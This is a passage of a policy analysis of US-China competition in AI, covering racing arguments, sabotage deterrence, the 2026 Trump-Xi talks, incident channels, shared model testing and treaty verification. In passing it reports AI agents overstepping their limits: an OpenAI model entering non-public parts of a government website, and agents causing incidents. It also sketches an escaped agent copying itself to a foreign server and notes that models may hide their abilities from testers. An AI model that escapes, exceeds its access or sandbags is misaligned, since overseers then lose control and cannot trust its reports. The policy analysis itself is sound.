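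Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines, send tiny drones to disable missiles and build near-perfect missile defences. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers could not easily disrupt them.

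Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese developers could compete, but he expected electricity and construction to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. In 2026, Chinese developers were still short of chips. He also thought that China could steal American algorithms or model weights unless laboratories became much more secure.

Others have since reached similar conclusions. A commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that democracies should seek "robust military superiority" through AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" should win the race and also avert the existential risks that the winner would still face. Cabinet members tend to state the conclusion without arguing for it. In a clip that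 Hass and colleagues played in June 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said only that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### Whether the lead has to be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI would keep China from dominating the United States and give American developers time to slow down and make AI safe. These goals conflict because slowing down uses up the lead, while preventing Chinese domination works best if America stays as far ahead as possible.

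Aschenbrenner calls two years a healthy lead and says two months would leave no margin. He suggests developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment. That would cut a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would use up almost all of the lead that independent testers measured in 2026.

Someone who thinks AI is easy to control can support racing without expecting the leader to slow down. The case then rests entirely on who would use the power better. But anyone who supports racing and considers loss of control a serious danger needs a reason to believe that the leader will slow down. A longer lead makes that possible, but it improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to do so.

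The evidence from 2026 on whether a lead would be used for safety is mixed. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for 25 days in total, but only after its agents had caused real incidents. President Trump used America's lead as a reason not to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, not commercial deals and looser export controls. The companies have therefore shown that they will use weeks of a lead for safety, but nobody has shown that they would use the months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

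There is a good argument for saving the time until late in AI development. A month of safety work just before superintelligence might be worth more than a month today, because researchers can learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful AI, and more capable systems can help with the research.

*Against racing to AGI* accepts that this may be true of technical research but gives three reasons why it does not justify racing. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Competition also pushes developers to assign staff and AI systems to capability work instead of safety. Finally, much safety research consists of tests that warn of danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test goes badly.

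### The case against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and, with Matthew Rendall, the paper on the triple risk, so neither paper independently supports the other. Both papers draw on *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against America's own interest, even if one ignores everyone else's. They accept most of their opponents' premises for the sake of argument: that AGI may come soon, that it could bring a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival may be racing. They add that speed makes several catastrophes more likely and that these would harm the winner too.

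The most serious of these dangers is losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Even if every system did what its user wanted, competing companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI until people could no longer take them back. Laws and institutions that could prevent this take years to build, and faster computers do little to speed up that work.

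A race could also lead to war. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI capability, so two rivals might each believe they would win. If one thought the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack while it still could. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo imagines Beijing concluding that chips made in Taiwan have brought American companies close to AGI, and moving against the island when it otherwise would not have.

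This danger follows from the first premise of the case for a lead. The more decisive the advantage from winning, the more reason the follower has to stop the leader by force before it wins. Aschenbrenner warns that the incentives to strike first will be tremendous, and proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return. But China would have to trust this promise knowing that the United States would soon be able to break it without consequence.

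Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war is certain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like ordinary computing. The risk would rise sharply if a government had clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The last danger is concentrated power, and it worries both camps. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with robot police who never disobey, whereas rulers have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. Democratic institutions make this less likely, but they have never had to restrain a government that no longer needed human soldiers to cooperate.

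### What if China races regardless?

The hardest question for people who oppose racing is whether America should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer it. They consider such certainty unrealistic because each side's conduct affects the other's. That is a reasonable reply to someone who is certain, but a president who thinks the opponent is 80% likely to race regardless still has to decide whether to race.

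Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If a few months could decide who gets superintelligence, a country could gain enormously by cheating.

One response is that a decisive advantage would be harder to win than he supposes. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's models, but not one that is a step or two behind. Spying also makes it hard to extend a lead. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of laboratory security, where level five can stop the best-funded state hackers. A leader whose model can be stolen has a short lead at best. If a decisive advantage is this hard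 to win, cheating on a treaty is less rewarding, but the case for refusing to compete is also weaker, since a country that falls slightly behind might not lose much by trying to catch up.

Some steps are worthwhile whether or not China is racing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason, and this could help even if the American and Chinese governments agreed on nothing else.

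### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, propose that states prevent a race by threatening to wreck each other's most dangerous projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The reasoning is as follows:

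1. A state will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controls the result or loses control of it.
2. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage.
3. Each state can therefore credibly threaten to disable the other's project, so neither has much to gain from starting one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

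*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The precedents it cites are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic bomb project. These show that sabotage can delay a programme, but they are weak evidence that threatening sabotage deters anyone. North Korea still built its bomb, and none of the three targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's.

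Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing, which would be difficult with AI. Testers who have a Chinese model's weights still disagree by several months about how advanced it is, and an unreleased model on a private server is much harder to judge. Nuclear deterrence mainly aims to prevent a launch, which is hard to miss, but the kind of training run MAIM would have to prevent may look like any other from outside.

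False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival begins a secret bid for superintelligence, and that spies would detect 90% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of their warnings would be correct, so a government that attacked after every warning would usually attack an innocent project.

Sabotage could also escalate. If AI helps companies fix their software and guard their buildings, cyberattacks and covert operations may stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles. Both sides also have to understand the rules. A Chinese laboratory might continue a training run without realising that Washington considered it a provocation.

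The United States can hinder a foreign data centre without hacking it, by refusing licences for its chips. China can restrict critical minerals, but this would affect AI laboratories much less directly, so China might turn to sabotage sooner.

Even if deterrence were stable at first, it would probably not last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less hardware to reach a given capability, and rivals will have no obvious building to threaten. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that states might train their AI systems to overpower rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI dangerous. But the paper does not reject deterrence, because an open race could also lead to nuclear war and it is unclear which risk is greater. A few years' delay could be valuable if governments used it to find a more lasting solution.

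### Whether it is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" because a race has a finish line. The Americans won the space race when they landed on the Moon, but no single achievement ends a competition in AI. Edelman similarly says that nobody will receive "some big memo" when AGI arrives. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the United States should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does with rules for medicines or cars, because neither side can win for good.

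They also argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's advances help its rivals progress. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. By contrast, Western companies have kept their lead in the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because factories and practical experience are harder to copy than ideas.

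The best objection to Arbel and Tokson's view is that AI might start to improve itself. A follower could then stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. At the frontier's recent pace, a six-month lag equals 7 points on Epoch's capabilities index. If progress became five times as fast, the same lag would equal 35 points, more than the 24 that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a runaway lead. They may be right, but changing the metaphor does not settle a prediction about technology.

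Arbel and Tokson concede that one side could win the race permanently by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Supporters of an American lead mean something close to this when they speak of a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson want these supporters to say so openly, so that voters can decide whether they want that kind of victory.

Calling the competition a race may also help to make it one. If Washington speeds up because it believes it is in a race, Beijing sees a threat and responds, and Washington takes the response as proof of the race. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes Aschenbrenner's essay on these grounds, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

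### What China is competing for

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chan's view that Beijing puts widespread use ahead of AGI supports their argument, as does the AI Plus plan.

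Chinese companies are a partial exception, since Alibaba is aiming for AGI and Z.ai for superintelligence. These aims matter because Alibaba can afford to pursue them, but they don't show that the Chinese state shares them. American labs also announced their plans for AGI long before the US government took much interest.

Official documents show that Beijing wants to compete. But China could meet the State Council's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 without being first to superintelligence, if it used AI better than anyone else. Edelman thinks competition is "more baked into the dynamic in China", while American politicians more often use it to justify policies after the fact.

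Some of the evidence against a race has become weaker since 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to the many leading open-weight models and the free movement of researchers, neither of which they would expect in a real race. By the end of 2026, Alibaba had kept its best model closed, China had proposed limits on exporting its most capable models, and the United States had restricted access to rented chips. Each step was also taken for other reasons, such as profit or fear of cyberattacks. Together, they make the competition look more like a race than it did a year earlier, but neither government is publicly known to have a large project to build superintelligence.

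### Chinese arguments about racing and slowing down

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review, criticises the language of a race as "not politically neutral" because American companies use it to seek investment and light regulation. Paraná argues that if each side assumes the other will exploit any restraint, speeding up seems rational to both. American export controls push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then persuades Washington to tighten the controls.

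The article recommends ways to talk about serious incidents, misuse and the decisions that people must always control, without claiming that the rivalry is imaginary or that cooperation could replace it. It also reports that Xi and Trump agreed in September that their countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other".

This argument suits Beijing, because Washington has less reason to restrict chips if there is no race. But American critics with no interest in helping Chinese companies have reached similar conclusions, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

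Chinese researchers and state media also objected to the American executives' call for a slowdown in September, because it could preserve the American lead. They reason that the United States is ahead in models and chips and a joint slowdown would hold both countries roughly where they are, so China would be agreeing to stay behind.

The Chinese critics' objection that a slowdown would make America's lead permanent is sound if both countries slow down together and America keeps its chip controls. It does not apply if only American companies slow down, because Chinese developers would then catch up. China might accept a joint slowdown more readily if it got something in return, such as access to more chips, but many people in Washington would see that as giving away the lead. Trump, by contrast, refuses to slow down because he does not want to give up America's advantage.

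Not everyone in China agrees. Zeng Yi's condition for building superintelligence, guaranteed control over it, is the same for whichever country is ahead.

### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

The case for racing depends first on whether superintelligence would give the leader lasting dominance. If it would not, a Chinese lead would be a serious but familiar problem. China might find weaknesses in American computer systems first, win more customers abroad and improve its weapons while the United States tried to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* notes that losing would be far less frightening in that case, because the other countries together could still resist the leader.

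If winning the race does bring dominance, the character of the winning government matters much more. Aschenbrenner points to China's mass surveillance, its imprisonment of Uyghurs and its treatment of Hong Kong as signs of how the Communist Party would use such power. Without claiming to know which values are right, he prefers democracies because they let people disagree and correct mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent.

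Triolo replies that American policy focuses on this speculative danger and ignores the good AI could do in China, for instance in medicine and climate science. He also says that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. This is somewhat reassuring about their present work, but a government that believed it could gain a decisive advantage would probably not leave the technology in civilian hands.

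China's political system might raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. A party that tolerates no rival centre of power has a strong motive to shut down an AI that threatens its authority. But officials in such a system may hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. Chinese developers also publish less about their safety work than the leading American developers do.

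A simple calculation shows how much worse a Chinese victory would have to be to justify racing. Suppose racing raises America's chance of coming first from 70% to 90% but also makes a catastrophe more likely. Count a safe American victory as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a safe Chinese victory as v. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% without racing and r with it, racing is better when

(1 − r)(0.9 + 0.1v) > 0.9(0.7 + 0.3v).

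| Chance of catastrophe if America races | Racing is better only if a safe Chinese victory is worth |
|---|---|
| 12% | less than 0.89 |
| 20% | less than 0.47 |
| 30% | less than 0, so worse than the catastrophe itself |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about China can disagree about racing. Someone who thinks a race adds little danger needs only a mild preference for an American victory to support racing, while someone who thinks it triples the danger should oppose it even if they would hate to live under Chinese dominance.

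People in different places will also choose different values for v. Many people in Taiwan would put it close to zero, as would Chinese dissidents. Supporters of the Chinese government would put it above 1, since they have as much reason to fear an American monopoly as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. A Brazilian software company that has lost easy access to American chips, and could lose Chinese models to an export ban, might put it near 1. At exactly 1, the company would not care who wins, so it would not accept any extra risk of catastrophe for the sake of an American victory.

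## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have reasons to talk despite their rivalry, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country could damage computers in the other. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither government has promised to slow AI development or said much about how the channel would work.

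### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it included no way to check compliance.

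Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. A July report in Asia Times (2026) suggests that the dialogue was still only planned ten weeks after the visit.

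Washington and Beijing also described the May meeting differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents a package of deals and a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American and Chinese accounts and concluded that the two governments meant different things by "stability".

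Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for the summit in Washington later that month, and their teams discussed a communication channel for AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). After the summit, the White House announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

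These commitments to meet and to build an alert channel set no limits on AI itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*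 (2026) reported. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific.

| Subject | Chinese account of Shenzhen | Bessent in November | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Xi said both countries should coordinate so that AI "always remains under human control" | Expected an exchange on keeping human judgement in command | Xi's remark, in the Chinese account |
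| Military decisions | No mention | Said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No published text |
| Testing before release | No mention | Expected an exchange of good practices | His prepared speech |
| Incident channel | No mention | Said the two sides had agreed to establish it | Statements by both governments in September |

Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's claim about military decisions but does not confirm it. VOA reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The Chinese account does record a decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could eventually cover AI in more detail.

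Bessent described the military agreement in two different ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

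A vague rule may achieve little in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He argued that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets can hardly judge it. The 2024 nuclear commitment covers far fewer decisions than the Shenzhen agreement as Bessent described it, but it is firmer because both governments published it.

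If the dialogue held a separate session in November, neither government seems to have announced it.

### Chips, distillation and the meeting in Miami

Disputes over technology have strained the talks but not stopped them. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, and Bessent threatened sanctions. The administration also announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). When Bessent and He spoke on 30 July, He expressed "serious concern" about American measures, but they agreed to improve communication, Transport Topics (2026) reported. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. The AI commitments the White House announced afterwards covered risks and incidents but not distillation.

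The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the administration and so had a reason to protect its relationship with the president. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

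The talks survived both disputes, but this is only weak evidence that they can withstand a serious crisis, since neither side has given up much for them so far. The disputes could do more damage once officials have to share something valuable. An American laboratory that hides its models' reasoning to prevent distillation will not want to send test transcripts to Beijing, and a Chinese laboratory under threat of sanctions has reason not to disclose how it trains its agents.

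Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting since May. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. Most of the issues known to be unresolved concern trade. AsiaOne reports that decisions on tariff cuts and the truce, which expires on 10 January, will probably be left to that meeting. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to end in late November. The talks may get harder in the new year, when a new Congress takes office and Democrats in it are expected to press for stricter chip controls.

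### What would happen if an agent escaped

Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have published one of the more detailed designs for an incident channel. They suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and that the Foreign Ministry run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent that gets out and copies itself to a server in Shanghai. Under their proposal, a warning might travel like this:

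1. Someone notices the agent. The laboratory's own monitoring might catch it, but the owner of the server might see it first, as Hugging Face did in July.
2. The laboratory tells CAISI, which already works with the main American developers.
3. The State Department alerts the Foreign Ministry, and technical staff on both sides join the exchange.
4. The Americans describe what the agent is doing, which networks it has reached, and how to recognise and stop it. They leave out intelligence and arguments about blame.
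5. Chinese officials check the server, isolate it and report what they found.

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a mature system for companies to report AI incidents to their own government. Neither government can warn the other about an incident it never learns of, even if the two have a channel for doing so.

The existing lines are also poorly suited to emergencies involving AI agents. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the Defense Telephone Link, while an agent could copy itself in minutes. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the new channel and use it for routine exchanges, so that staff know each other before an emergency.

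Another IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing forum in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. The forum would be modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled meetings under that agreement in 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. This is a reason to keep discussion of laboratory accidents out of military channels. The armed forces would still need their own line for cases like the one described in a 2024 Lawfare article, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington wants Beijing to know that the system's behaviour is unintended.

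The two governments would also have to decide how serious an incident must be to count. Elmgren and Koh count an event if it endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records, EconoTimes reported. This incident would probably fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold. But if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for espionage. A good threshold would depend on how an incident looks to the victim as well as how much damage it does.

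Either side might stay silent even when an incident clearly qualifies. A company may fear lawsuits and lost customers, and a government may not want to expose a weakness in one of its leading laboratories. If the escaped agent has copied its own weights, warning the rival also reveals their location. The country that receives the warning can't be sure that the "accident" wasn't an attack. Elmgren and Koh would leave state attacks to other channels, but in the first few hours officials may not know which kind of incident they face.

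The incentive to call about an accident is strongest when the other country will find out anyway and might retaliate, and weakest when a laboratory thinks it can deal with the problem unnoticed. A working channel could therefore prevent some dangerous misunderstandings but still leave each government with a very incomplete picture of the other's accidents.

### Which tests are safe to share

Bessent's proposed exchange of test methods could help both countries find dangers in models before release. Sheehan considers this one of the most valuable things the talks could produce, especially for models that might design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. However, some information about testing also helps a developer build the ability being tested.

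| What a country could share | Benefit for safety | Possible help to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers it tests for | Reveals gaps in the other country's tests | Very little |
| The time, tools and number of attempts a model gets | Makes results comparable | Some hints on getting the most out of a model |
| The test tasks and automatic scoring | Lets the other country repeat the test | Ready-made training exercises |
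| Methods for drawing out hidden abilities | Stops testers underestimating a model | Better performance on the same tasks |
| Results for an unreleased model | Gives early warning of a danger | Evidence of what is possible, and of the model's weaknesses |

The tasks are sensitive because an automatically scored test also gives a developer what it needs for reinforcement learning. AISI could safely tell a Chinese laboratory how it scores attacks on its simulated company networks. But if the laboratory had a copy of one of those networks, it could train an agent by letting it attack thousands of times and rewarding each further step. Sharing the tasks could also make the test unreliable, since a model trained on them might do unusually well or learn to hide what it can do.

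Sheehan's rule is to choose methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so experts would have to judge each method. He suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing if detailed exchanges seem too risky. He would leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial "Track Two" talks between experts. Think tanks and universities already host an informal network of these talks, according to Ruwitch's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

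### Safety in parallel or an agreement to slow down

Sharing tests is part of an approach Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate AI because it considers regulation essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share selected methods and explain their rules to each other. He argues that Americans could also learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its controls on speech.

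Sheehan's proposal does not require the two governments to trust each other. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes the danger of escaped agents "very seriously", the Americans can ask how Chinese laboratories test for it and judge from the answers whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan thinks such exchanges would keep each government from assuming that the other has abandoned safety altogether. But an American official who learned that Chinese tests were weak might see this as another reason to hurry.

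Sheehan opposes giving China access to chips in exchange for safety measures. He argues that a government that tightens its rules only to win a concession will carry them out half-heartedly, and that Washington should walk away if Beijing offers only such a trade. His position is reasonable for technical cooperation, but a slowdown would be harder to separate from chips, because China would probably want something in return for staying behind.

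The main weakness of safety in parallel is that it doesn't directly change the pace of development. A government that fears falling behind may reject a safeguard that delays each of its new models by three months, even though it would accept the same delay if it applied to both countries. A binding agreement could solve that problem, but Sheehan thinks one with real force is probably impossible for now and would treat it as a "bonus". He concedes that his approach may not be enough.

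Safety in parallel would make a slowdown treaty easier to write, because officials would already share definitions and test methods. It can begin without inspectors, but a slowdown would last only if each country could detect cheating by the other soon enough to respond.

### What inspectors could count

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain number of operations, inspectors would start with chips, because few companies make advanced ones and large runs need thousands of them. Under the assumptions used earlier, a run the size of GPT-5's would occupy about 21,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days.

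Unrecorded chips would make inspection difficult. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a training run on GPT-5's scale in under six weeks. Smuggling makes it hard to establish how many Nvidia chips China has, and foreign inspectors would also need access to Huawei's production records.

Electricity use provides another check, though a rough one. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 21,000 of them need about 30 megawatts. That is 1% of the three gigawatts of data centre capacity that Malaysia was adding over a few years, so a run of this size could take place inside an ordinary commercial site. A run ten times as large would be easier to spot from its power supply and cooling equipment, but these would not reveal what the chips were computing.

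A limit on large training runs would also miss much of what makes agents better:

- **Algorithms.** By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot brought Kimi K2.5 close to GPT-5's level with about an eleventh of the compute, so a limit at a fifth of GPT-5's compute would have allowed it. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.
- **Post-training.** If SemiAnalysis's estimates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend far more compute on post-training than on pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks from outside like an agent serving customers.
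- **Rented compute.** A Chinese company could train in Malaysia or Brazil, so inspectors would need those governments' help. The November chip rule makes suppliers find out who uses foreign data centres. Those records could help verify an agreement, although Washington wants them for enforcing its own restrictions.

Inspectors would therefore need a way to check what a chip has been doing. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced the snapshot. They would also track chips from the factory onwards. The design is meant to keep the developer's data and methods secret from the inspectors.

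Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share f of a country's registered chips and inspectors checked n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one chip from that run would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a run uses 1% of the chips, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of detecting it. If it uses 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the run uses registered chips and that every chip saves accurate snapshots. Checking registered chips would not detect a run on unregistered chips.

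Shavit's proposal depends on solving technical problems that he described as unsolved, including how a developer can prove that its records are genuine. Chips already in use would need new software that their owners could not disable. The politics could be as hard as the engineering, because Beijing is unlikely to accept monitoring software that only Americans control, given that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20 chip.

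Evaluators inside a laboratory, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could ask about new algorithms and look at post-training, which chips cannot reveal. But a foreign evaluator who understood this work could also take its secrets home, and a laboratory could hide a project in another building. An agreement limited to the largest data centres would be much easier to check than a general slowdown, but developers could obey it and still improve their agents through better algorithms and post-training.
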